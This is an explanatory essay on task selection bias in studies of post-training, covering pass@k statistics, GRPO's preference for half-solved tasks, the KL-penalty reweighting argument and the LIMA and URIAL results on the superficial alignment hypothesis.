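# Task selection bias in studies of what post-training does to models

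## Post-training, its measures and the tasks it is tested on

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pre-training the model learns to predict text, and in post-training developers shape its behavior and performance. Researchers disagree about whether post-training brings out abilities the model gained in pre-training or can add new ones, and there are experiments supporting each view. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test tasks. Most studies use tasks that the model could already solve some of the time before post-training, and on such tasks almost any gain looks like the release of an old ability. Task selection bias is the error of drawing a conclusion about post-training in general from tasks that researchers chose, knowingly or not, by how well the model did on them before post-training.

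### From predicting text to answering questions

In one school problem, Anna runs 100 metres in 20 seconds, and students choose her average speed from (A) 2, (B) 5, (C) 20 and (D) 25 metres per second.

Pre-training adjusts a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, 5.9 trillion tokens for the open model in *Olmo 3* (2025). The result is called a base model. Nothing in this training requires the model to answer questions, so a base model given Anna's problem may solve it or may continue with another exam question. Modern base models are better prepared to answer questions than this suggests, because many developers finish pre-training with selected data, a stage called mid-training. Olmo 3's mid-training data included mathematics problems, question answering and instruction following.

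Supervised fine-tuning gives the model example answers and raises the probability of producing them. For example, someone writes out the division 100 / 20 = 5 and ends with the answer "B", and the model learns to produce text of that kind. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many kinds of request at once. The examples can come from people, from the model's own checked answers or from a stronger model. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that the source matters, because a stronger model's solutions may contain something the base model would never have produced.

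In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Two correct solutions to Anna's problem can earn different rewards because one explains the division better. A penalty usually keeps the trained model close to the one it started from.

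Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judgement with a program that checks the answer. The model writes, say, eight solutions to Anna's problem. Those that end in B get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. A common algorithm called GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, then pushes the model towards the solutions above the average and away from those below it. If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

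Safety tuning uses the same methods to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave safely. It should not affect how well the model solves Anna's problem. But if a user asks for a lethal dose, which takes similar arithmetic to work out from an amount per kilogram of body weight, the tuned model should refuse. It would then fail a test made up of such requests, even though its arithmetic is no worse than before.

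### Counting successes

The base success rate is the probability that one attempt by the base model solves a given task, under a stated prompt. Pass@1 is the average of that probability over a set of tasks, which is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single task with success rate p, and independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

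1 − (1 − p)^k

so a base model that gets Anna's problem right one time in ten has an 88% chance of getting it right at least once in twenty. In practice researchers draw some larger number n of attempts, count the c correct ones, and use the estimator that Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, set out: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks, where C(a, b) counts the ways to pick b things out of a. With 2 correct attempts out of 8, the estimate for k = 4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

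A half-solved task is one that the base model solves in some attempts but not all. An unsolved task is one that the base model never solves in a large, stated number of attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) stresses that no amount of sampling can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one, which is why the number must be stated. After a thousand failures in a row, the success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Eight failures are very weak evidence, because a model that solves a problem one time in ten will fail eight times in a row in 43% of cases.

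Pass@k can also overstate a model's ability. Blind guessing on Anna's four options gives a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@16 of 99%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) reports a less artificial case, in which a base model reached a pass@k of 100% after 8,192 attempts on a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers. Pass@k also depends on the sampling settings. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that choosing tokens more randomly raised pass@k at large k, with no change to the model. One remedy for guessing is to read a sample of the successful attempts and check whether the reasoning is sound. Qu adopts this from Yue and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025).

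### When the format fails and the ability is there

Anna's problem is a real test item. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gave it to a small base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and to a version of that model trained by RLVR. The base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model also chose B, but wrote the letter inside a box, using a typesetting command common in mathematics. A scoring program that reads only the box marks the base model wrong and the trained model right. On 500 questions from the same benchmark, that program measured a gain of 30.6 points from RL. A program that also accepts a plainly stated answer outside the box measured a gain of 9.8 points on the same outputs.

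Lyu repeated the comparison on four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside the mathematics they had trained on. Removing the effect of format reduced the average reported gain from 22.5 points to 4.0, and format accounted for 82% of the pooled total. On a 32-billion-parameter pair from another training recipe, format accounted for almost none of the gain, since that base model boxes its answers when prompted to. No standard correction therefore applies to published gains, and measuring the effect of format requires rescoring the outputs.

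An earlier essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak and colleagues, 2025), compared the base-model scores in seven RL papers with official or standardised figures and found that most of the papers had reported them far too low. A reader objected that a better scoring set-up might raise the trained models' scores by just as much. Chandak and colleagues agreed that re-evaluating every model on one set-up would be ideal, but as far as they knew, the papers had not released the trained models. Lyu's rescoring used public models, so it answers that objection directly.

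The prompt can do even more damage than the scoring. Some base models, given a bare question, continue the text instead of answering it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, saw this most often in DeepSeek-V3-Base, and a suitable template, the fixed wording around a question, made the DeepSeek and Llama models they tested answer more often. With the Qwen2.5 models it went the other way. These are the scores of one untrained base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

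| Prompt | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| R1 template, which asks for reasoning and answer inside tags | 0.0 |
| Qwen's own mathematics template | 50.6 |
| Four worked examples before the question | 61.6 |
| The question alone | 69.0 |

A researcher who had tried only the R1 template would have concluded that this model cannot do mathematics. Giving the base model and the trained model the same prompt, as Yue and colleagues did for fairness, doesn't fully solve the problem, because often only the trained model has been trained with that prompt.

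### Unlocking and instilling

Unlocking means making a capability the model already has easy to reach, which many papers call eliciting. Instilling means giving the model a capability it lacked, which many papers call teaching or creating. Both can produce the same rise in accuracy, so the rise alone doesn't show which one happened.

Suppose a laboratory runs RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B under the R1 template, and the model's MATH500 score rises from 0 to 69. The whole gain could be unlocking, because the same model scores 69 without any training when the template is removed. Now suppose that Anna's distance is given in lorns, a unit invented last week, and that there are no answer options to guess from. The base model scores 0% on such problems, and fine-tuning on examples that reveal the length of a lorn raises its score to 69%. That gain is instilling, because no prompt could have drawn it out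 of the base model without giving the conversion away. The scores before and after training are the same in both cases. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent capability may look just like an absent one if we judge by behaviour alone.

The border between the two is a matter of degree. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of text, the right answer included, so a capability the model "lacked" can only mean one that was out of practical reach. Li and Liu define what is within reach by the budget for sampling, search and training, and they show what one common kind of RL does inside those limits. Where training maximises reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from the base model, the best possible result is

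q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

Here p₀ is the base model's probability of answer y to question x, q is the trained model's, and R is the reward. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β). At β = 0.25, this factor is about 55, which raises a success rate of 10% to 86% but a success rate of one in a million only to about one in 18,000. Such training reweights answers the base model can already produce. But much RLVR drops the penalty, as Liu and colleagues do, so the formula does not prove that reinforcement learning can only unlock abilities the base model already has.

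In an intermediate case, a model might reliably convert lorns to metres and reliably divide, yet never do both in one answer. Qu calls such a task composition-limited and counts success on it after training as more than a sharpening of existing probabilities. Whether training has instilled a capability here depends partly on whether "capability" means the separate skills or their combination, and some of the disagreement in the literature is about what that word means.

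The superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pre-training, and that post-training mainly selects a style and format. The name comes from LIMA, a 2023 paper on fine-tuning with few examples. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, agrees that post-training draws on latent ability but rejects the word "superficial", because RL on mathematics problems changes much more than style.

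The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a model performs in an evaluation and how well it could perform with better prompting, tools or fine-tuning. The gap was at least 69 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B under the R1 template.

### Where the base model's performance picks the tasks

Tasks are selected at three points: researchers pick benchmarks, developers choose which prompts to keep for training, and evaluators keep tests because they give a usable score.

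Researchers have mostly tested post-training on mathematics, and mostly with Qwen models. Liu and colleagues suggest a reason for choosing Qwen: of the base models they tried, Qwen2.5 most often reached a correct answer within eight attempts, which makes it a convenient place to start RL. Wu and colleagues show that this choice can make correct rewards seem less important than they are, because random rewards helped where the model was already good at the task. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B from 40.8% to 57.5% on MATH500, more than half the gain from correct rewards. They lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model that is weaker at mathematics, from 32.5% to 26.8%. On logic puzzles that the Llama model almost never solved, random rewards lowered its score from 0.8% to zero, while correct rewards raised it to 21.0%.

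Training prompts are selected deliberately because, as explained above for GRPO, a group of answers that are all right or all wrong carries no signal. *DAPO* (Yu et al., 2025) therefore discards every prompt on which the sampled answers all succeed or all fail. *sGPO* (2026) drops prompts that the model solves more than 75% of the time and sets aside those it fails eight times out of eight, though it mixes a fraction of these back in. *SWE-Master* (2026), which trains models to repair software, tried each problem 3 to 12 times, found that most were always solved or always failed, and kept only the rest. A textbook chapter from Manning describes training on problems the model solves 20–80% of the time as the common practice.

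A developer who wants a better model loses little by filtering out prompts by difficulty. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a difficulty filter flagged 218 of 1,023 training prompts under all five random seeds. Removing them took away 21% of the prompts but only 5% of the expected training signal, mainly because the model had never solved 83% of them in any sampled attempt. But researchers need those prompts to find out whether RL can teach a model to do what it could not do before. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) also raises a practical objection, arguing that DAPO's rule biases training towards a narrow band of medium-difficulty problems and may hold back progress on hard ones. Its own method instead samples more attempts on hard prompts.

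Evaluators have a similar motive. A test cannot rank models if they all score zero or all score near the maximum. The developers of Olmo 3 looked for benchmarks and metrics that show signal at small scale, and removed benchmarks too noisy to guide decisions. *Signal and Noise* (2025) recommends choosing, among benchmarks for similar abilities, the one with the higher signal-to-noise ratio at a given model size. This advice is sensible for building models, but it also favours tests in the middle range, where the base model has some success and room to improve. On GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, Olmo 3's larger base model already scores 80.6%, so post-training can add at most 19.4 points. Both works deal with general benchmarks. Evaluators may well choose tests for dangerous capabilities differently, because those tests serve another purpose.

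### What hangs on the answer

Whether post-training mostly unlocks existing abilities affects how developers spend their money, because if it does, they have to put any new ability into the base model first. Interconnects reports that a revised post-training recipe raised one small model's average score from 35 to 48 with most of its pre-training unchanged, and takes this as a sign of how much unused ability a base model has. The same essay concedes that post-training can teach new skills, and that the hard part is knowing when a skill is entirely new. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested very small models on synthetic arithmetic and found that splitting a fixed budget between mid-training and RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

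Safety tuning may not last if it leaves harmful abilities in place and only makes them harder to reach, because somebody who can fine-tune the model may easily get them back. According to Donoway and colleagues, a latent capability may take very little data and computing power to bring out, which puts it within reach of people with few resources, whereas having to teach the model a capability is a higher and more predictable barrier.

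The same uncertainty applies when a model fails a dangerous-capability test, which checks whether it could help with, say, building a weapon. A score of zero could mean that the model lacks the ability, but it could also mean that the prompt was wrong, the scoring program missed the answer, or the model refused. The failure is much less reassuring in any of those other cases.

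## How choosing half-solved tasks distorts a result

A score near the maximum can be as uninformative as a score of zero. If a base model solves nearly every task in a benchmark given enough attempts, almost no tasks are left that could reveal new abilities, even if training produced them. Much of the evidence that post-training only unlocks existing abilities comes from benchmarks like this.

### Two tasks, four benchmarks

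Take two tasks. On the first, training raises the success rate p from 0.02 to 0.6. On the second, training raises it from 0.0001 to 0.3. With 256 attempts at each, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives:

- First task: 1 − 0.98^256 = 99.4% before training, and 100% after.
- Second task: 1 − 0.9999^256 = 2.5% before training, and 100% after.

Both gains are large when measured by single attempts, but when measured by pass@256, the first nearly vanishes and the second is enormous. A researcher would conclude from the first task alone that the base model could already do it, and from the second alone that training had taught the model something.

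Real benchmarks mix the two kinds, and the mixture decides the result:

| Share of tasks like the first | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@256, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% → 60.0% | 99.4% → 100% |
| 90% | 1.8% → 57.0% | 89.7% → 100% |
| 50% | 1.0% → 45.0% | 51.0% → 100% |
| 10% | 0.2% → 33.0% | 12.2% → 100% |

The effect of training on each kind of task is the same in every row, but the top row looks like pure unlocking and the bottom row looks like a lot of instilling.

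Because training sometimes makes a task harder, the mix of tasks can even determine whether pass@256 rises or falls. Suppose training lowers p from 0.02 to 0.0001 on 5 tasks in 100, and the other 95 are like the first task. Pass@256 then falls from 99.4% to 95.1%, even though single-attempt accuracy rises from 2% to 57%. If ten of those 95 are replaced with tasks like the second task, pass@256 instead rises with training, from 89.7% to 95.1%.

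*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that if RL enhances reasoning, the trained model should solve more problems than the base model when both get many attempts. Its main evidence that RL does not enhance reasoning is that base models tend to catch up as attempts increase. But this test has almost no chance of detecting an improvement on tasks the base model can already solve by occasional lucky guesses. Suppose a problem has 50 plausible answers and the base model picks one at random, so it is right 2% of the time. Training then teaches it a real method that works 60% of the time. Training has instilled a new ability, yet pass@256, the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts, rises only from 99.4% to 100%. Reading the solutions would reveal the difference, which is why Yue and colleagues checked some by hand.

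The choice of k matters in the same way. With 30,000 attempts instead of 256, the base model's chance of solving the second task rises from 2.5% to 95%, and the case that training instilled the ability largely disappears. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, but they reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a realistic number. That reply is fair for the problems those models solved. But any k sets a boundary at a success rate of roughly 1/k, and the verdict depends on how many of the benchmark's tasks lie on each side of it.

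### Why training favours half-solved tasks

Training with GRPO repeats the selection. For each prompt the model writes a group of G answers, and each answer gets a weight, called its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose c of the G answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Each correct answer then has an advantage of √((G − c)/c), and each wrong answer has an advantage of −√(c/(G − c)). If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If four of eight are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1. If none or all are correct, every advantage is zero.

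*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) adds up these contributions. The update from one prompt is a direction, pointing from the average wrong answer towards the average correct one, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(c(G − c))/G, where c of the G answers are correct. For groups of eight, this multiplier is 0.50 when half the answers are correct and 0.33 when only one is, so a single success still gives two thirds of the maximum multiplier. Hard prompts contribute little because the model so rarely gets even one answer right.

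The chance that a group has mixed outcomes is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G:

| Success rate p | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% |
| 0.02 | 15% | 28% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.16% |

With eight answers per group (G = 8), the average multiplier is about 0.46 for a task the model solves half the time (p = 0.5) and 0.0026 for one it solves once in a thousand attempts (p = 0.001), a ratio of about 176. With unlimited group sizes, the multiplier would be √(p(1 − p)) and the ratio only 16, so most of the extra weight on half-solved tasks comes from sampling so few answers. Larger groups reduce this effect, but the model needs about 700 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success at p = 0.001.

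*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the problems that yield almost no signal the "dead zone". On its hard problem set, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of problems within 16 attempts. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that the algorithm gives a rare correct answer a large advantage even if the model got there by luck. On a very hard problem with a guessable answer, RL could easily reinforce a guess first.

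Clipping, another part of the algorithm, also slows the growth of rare behavior. It limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability. *DAPO* explains that under the usual 20% limit, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012, while one at 0.9 is effectively unlimited. At that rate, the rare token needs 22 rounds to reach 0.5, and it must appear in a successful answer in every round. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28%, which reduces this to 16 rounds.

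Developers commonly filter out uniform groups. *DAPO*'s version, dynamic sampling, keeps drawing prompts, with 16 answers to each, until mixed groups fill the batch. This raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of the changes the developers tested in sequence. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) starts from the same recipe and gives extra weight to rare correct answers on hard prompts, but when a prompt has no correct answers, there is nothing to weight. One advantage of dynamic sampling over a filter that runs once before training is that it tests prompts on the current model, so a prompt that the model fails now can return when the model has improved.

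The preference for half-solved tasks extends beyond mathematics. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), which deals with safety tuning, proves that a prompt on which the model always fails or always succeeds produces no gradient under GRPO, and concludes that such prompts are "mathematically redundant". The proof is correct for the current group of responses, but in safety tuning, omitting these prompts means omitting the requests that the model handles worst. *EP-GRPO* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that the share of groups without a gradient differs sharply between tasks. Whole subjects can therefore drop out in a similar way when developers train on several kinds of task together.

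*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tried to measure the harm. Across training checkpoints, the share of problems for which the model gave no correct answer had a correlation of −0.86 with its relative performance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a better model will fail completely on fewer problems whatever made it better.

An RLVR run therefore mostly trains on tasks where any gain will look like unlocking an existing ability rather than instilling a new one. If researchers then find that the gains are concentrated on tasks the base model could already solve sometimes, the finding partly reflects how RLVR works and partly reflects which tasks were in the training batches.

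### Tasks that only look unsolved

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake by calling a task unsolved after 16 failures. A model that solves a task with probability p = 0.05 will fail 16 times in a row with probability 0.95^16, or 44%. The researchers will therefore include many tasks that the model can already solve occasionally, and some of those tasks will seem to have been learned when they are retested, even without any training.

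Suppose a base model has a 5% chance on each attempt of solving any of 500 tasks, and can't solve another 500 at all. After 16 attempts at each task, it will have solved none of the second group and will have failed on about 220 of the first, so the researchers will list about 720 tasks as unsolved. If the same model, with no further training, tries each of those tasks 16 more times, it will solve about 123 of them, or 17%. Had the researchers applied RL between the two rounds, and had it done nothing, they could still have reported that RL solved 123 tasks the base model couldn't.

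Choosing tasks by their measured scores leads to regression to the mean. A score depends partly on ability and partly on luck, so the tasks with the lowest scores tend to be ones where the model was unlucky. When they are measured again, the luck is average and the scores go up. Scores on tasks chosen because the base model solved them tend to fall for the same reason. Suppose a task with p = 0.05 is listed as solved because the base model succeeded once in 16 attempts. Even if training leaves p unchanged, the model has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts in the next round, and it will look as though training had destroyed an ability.

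Researchers can correct the baseline by using separate samples to select tasks and to measure the base model. In the example, they would use the first 16 attempts only to draw up the list, then run 16 new attempts with the base model and 16 with the trained one. The base model would score 17% on the new attempts, and only a higher score from the trained model would count as an improvement. The list would still contain 220 tasks that the base model can sometimes solve. Reducing that number takes more attempts during selection. With about 90 per task, the chance that the base model fails every attempt at a task it solves 5% of the time is below 1%.

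Even very large samples leave some doubt. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) sampled many problems 8,192 times. It calculates, at 95% confidence, that a problem with no success in that many attempts could still have a success rate as high as 0.037%, or about one in 2,700. A problem with a success rate of exactly one in 8,192 has a 63% chance of at least one success in 8,192 attempts. If researchers compared a model with itself on such problems, using 8,192 attempts each time, they would record about 23% of the problems as gained and another 23% as lost.

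### What a KL penalty allows

There is a theoretical argument that RL can only unlock, and it doesn't depend on any benchmark. It rests on the formula given earlier for training with a penalty on drifting from the base model, which takes only a few steps to derive. Fix one question, and let p₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer y and q(y) the probability that the trained model does. Training maximises

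Σ q(y)·R(y) − β · Σ q(y)·log( q(y) / p₀(y) )

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they separate. β sets the price of separating. Because the probabilities q(y) must add up to 1, we introduce a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero:

R(y) − β·[log( q(y) / p₀(y) ) + 1] − λ = 0

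Solving for q(y) gives

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp( R(y)/β ) · exp( −1 − λ/β )

The last factor is the same for every answer, so its only job is to make the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum is therefore proportional to the base model's probability times exp(reward/β). If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, the success rate goes from p to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p·e^(1/β))

Training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. An answer with probability zero stays at zero, and if the base model gave one correct solution ten times as often as another, so does the trained model. Wu and colleagues also show that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the optimum approaches the distribution we would get by sampling from the base model and discarding every wrong answer. On this account, training finds no new solutions and only reduces the searching needed to reach those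 the base model could already produce.

The reasoning is sound, but it allows for very large gains. At β = 0.1, the odds of success rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Pure reweighting can therefore raise a success rate from 0.01% to 69%. The base model would usually fail such a task 256 times in a row, so the gain would count as instilling under a pass@256 test. Reweighting could even explain gains on a task with no success in 8,192 attempts, since the true success rate could still be 0.037%, which would rise to 89%.

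In practice the penalty is often much weaker. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) describes a constant coefficient of 0.001 as the current standard. With that value, the formula gives a factor of e^1000, a number with 435 digits. This is only a rough guide, because implementations differ in how they scale rewards and average the penalty, but a penalty this small hardly limits the model. *DAPO* removes it, on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started.

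Training is limited by the search for successful answers. The formula describes the best possible distribution, as if training could weigh every answer the model might give, but real training learns only from the answers it samples. At a success rate of p = 0.0001, the first success takes 10,000 attempts on average, or 625 groups of 16 on one prompt.

Standardising advantages also makes GRPO's objective somewhat different from the one above. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) analyses GRPO with a KL penalty and shows that, under repeated ideal updates, the success rate converges to a fixed point that depends on the initial rate and the penalty, and is always higher than the initial rate. The amplification is therefore not limited to the simpler objective.

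### The case for a leash

The best version of the argument in *The Invisible Leash?* avoids the problem with exact zeros. Wu and colleagues compare the set of questions a model can solve before and after RLVR, counting a question as solvable if the model's probability of solving it is above a small threshold. The threshold is just high enough that thousands of attempts would normally reveal a success. If RLVR found an appreciable number of new solutions, the set should grow.

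In Wu and colleagues' data, the set of questions a model can solve mostly shrinks after RL. An unusually long RL run raised ProRL-1.5B's average single-attempt accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 54.5% to 65.4%. But across 3,404 questions in mathematics and other subjects, with at least 1,024 attempts at each, the trained model lost 163 questions that its starting model had solved and gained 36. Luck can't explain this imbalance, because two samples from the same model would produce equal numbers of gains and losses on average. Seven other comparisons also showed more losses than gains, though in some the difference was small. On one set of puzzles, Wu and colleagues also rewrote the prompts and loosened the scoring so that the starting model would not fail on format alone.

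The starting model had already been fine-tuned on the output of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, so it is not strictly a base model, and the comparison shows what RLVR adds after that step. The mix of questions also matters, because the starting model solved 2,563 of the 3,404 and left only 841 that RL could add. ProRL lost 6.4% of the solved questions and gained 4.3% of the unsolved ones, a much milder contrast than 163 to 36. Another model, Skywork-OR1-7B, lost more questions than it gained (86 against 26), but it gained a larger share of the unsolved questions (4.1%) than it lost of the solved ones (3.1%). If these rates held on other questions, Skywork would show a net gain on any benchmark where its starting model failed more than about 43% of the questions; it failed 19% of the questions in this one.

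Two of the puzzles show how much the number of attempts matters. One asks the model to color a graph of 20 points so that no two linked points match, and the other asks for the odds of dice rolls. The starting model almost never solved either in a single attempt. At 4,096 attempts it reached 90% on the graphs and 86% on the dice, against 100% for ProRL on both. Wu and colleagues count the graphs as a case where RL expanded what the model could solve and the dice as a case where RL preserved what it could already solve, though the gap at 4,096 attempts was wider on the dice. The difference is that they show the dice results up to 8,192 attempts, where the starting model reached 100%, and the graph results only up to 4,096. An earlier version of the paper listed the dice under expansion.

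Another problem with using the reweighting formula to explain the losses is that pass@k cannot fall on any question, for any k, if training multiplies the odds of success on every question by a factor greater than one. The current version of *The Invisible Leash?* proves this. An earlier version concluded from the same formula that RLVR must narrow the range of a model's answers and could thereby lower pass@k at large k. The current version gives a counterexample to the claim about narrowing. If a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10%, multiplying the odds of success by nine makes them equally likely, so the model's answers become more varied. When a trained model really does lose questions, then, its training did not follow the ideal formula. That weakens the formula as a description of real training, and with it the argument that real training can only reweight.

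Li and Liu make a more careful case, borrowing the idea of free energy from physics. A physical system at a given temperature favors low-energy states but still spreads over many others. In their analogy, high reward corresponds to low energy and β to temperature, with the base model's distribution as the starting point. They argue that a rise in performance cannot by itself show that RL created a capability, though they don't claim that RL never does so. Under the formula, reweighting alone can produce sudden and large improvements, because a rare answer overtakes a common one once its reward advantage, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio of the common answer's original probability to the rare one's.

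Li and Liu sort post-training into four situations. In the first and easiest, the base model already behaves as wanted most of the time, and training makes it reliable. In the second, the behavior is in the tail of the distribution, so it is rare in single attempts but turns up with enough samples. They count both as elicitation. In the third, the behavior is behind a barrier, meaning the model would have to get through a long series of unlikely steps before earning any reward. Crossing it requires changing how the model arrives at its answers, such as by adding a search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools. In the fourth, the base model gives the behavior no probability at all, and new information is needed.

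If RL beats ordinary fine-tuning, Li and Liu say, the fair control is fine-tuning on the base model's own successful answers, selected by the same program that supplies the reward. If this control does equally well, the reward's contribution was to select answers the base model had already found.

Still, the line between tail and barrier is hard to draw. Suppose the second task from the beginning, with p = 0.0001, has ten steps that the base model gets right 40% of the time each. Raising each step to 89% raises the chance of a complete solution to about 0.3. Training has then made success on the whole task 3,000 times as likely by roughly doubling the reliability of steps the model could already do. Li and Liu accept that what counts as accessible depends on the base model, sampling method, scoring method and computing budget, and they offer the concept as a diagnostic aid with no unique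 measure. Two laboratories could therefore study the same model and disagree about whether training had created anything new, without either being mistaken.

### Learning on one task from another

The reweighting formula treats each question as if the model had separate parameters for it. In a neural network, all questions share the same weights, so training on one changes the answers to others. This can make a model fail questions it used to solve, but it can also help it learn tasks with a success rate of practically zero. In one experiment by Prakash and Buvanesh, a small model never found the correct path in a certain kind of graph, and RL on those graphs alone didn't help. The model learned to solve them after Prakash and Buvanesh added easier graphs to the training set.

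Shared weights don't automatically remove the barrier. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a simplified language model in which all questions share weights. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, RL needs a number of checked answers proportional to 1/α. If the base model is barely better than choosing tokens at random, α shrinks exponentially with the length of the answer, and the number needed can grow just as fast. With ten possible tokens at each of 20 positions, random choice succeeds once in 10^20 attempts. Checking the answer after every token removes the exponential growth, because the model can get each position right before moving to the next.

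This is the strongest theoretical support for the leash, since it doesn't assume that questions are independent. But the proof uses a linear model, trains only its last layer, and assumes each question has exactly one correct answer. The exponential figure is also a worst case. A training set that happens to contain the right easier tasks can do far better, as it did with the graphs.

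## Fine-tuning on few examples and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The claim that post-training mostly teaches style goes back to *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. They found that people often liked the model's answers as much as those of commercial chatbots, and took this as strong evidence for the claim, which they named the superficial alignment hypothesis. But they tested the model on requests such as planning a trip or advising a parent, and a large base model's training data already contains many answers to such requests.

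### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues took 750 of their examples from online communities: 400 answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces from a Reddit forum for fiction. They wrote 200 more themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The questions varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

The team wrote 230 test prompts and took another 70 from AskReddit, a question forum. Crowd workers compared the answers of the new model, also called LIMA, with those of other chatbots. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Zhou and colleagues also read 50 of LIMA's answers and judged that 44 met the request and 25 were excellent.

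Some smaller experiments supported the same conclusion. Training 7-billion-parameter models on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grades ChatGPT gave their answers. When the team added 30 conversations to LIMA's training set, the share of excellent replies in longer chats rose from 45% to 76%. Zhou and colleagues infer that the model had learned to converse during pre-training, and they are surely right, since 30 conversations are far too few to learn it from.

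The evidence is much weaker for capabilities in general. Zhou and colleagues reported no scores on mathematics or coding benchmarks, where an answer is right or wrong. They compared LIMA only with models that had been through post-training, so the comparison can't show how much the 1,000 examples improved on the base model. People choosing between two answers may well prefer a fluent wrong one.

Zhou and colleagues reason that if post-training mainly teaches style, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a model "sufficiently". A forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, objects that they never define "sufficiently" and that the results are unusually bare without benchmark tests. It also argues that the hypothesis would be false if small sets were not enough. But success with small sets wouldn't show that the hypothesis is true, because a thousand examples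 could be enough for chat even if post-training can teach mathematics with a million.

### Prompts instead of training

If post-training only selects a style, a good prompt should work nearly as well. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a method called URIAL, which puts the same 1,011-token prompt before every question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt describes how a helpful assistant behaves, then gives three example questions and answers.

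GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary instructions on a scale from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT graded the safety of the answers to 200 harmful ones. These are the average scores:

| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL prompt | Official post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Three examples can't teach a model the contents of 1,000 varied answers, so URIAL's result is better evidence of unlocking than LIMA's. But it applies only to the kind of task Lin and colleagues tested. They note that open models were weak at coding and mathematics with or without URIAL, and that training may still be necessary for those tasks and for agents that act in an environment.

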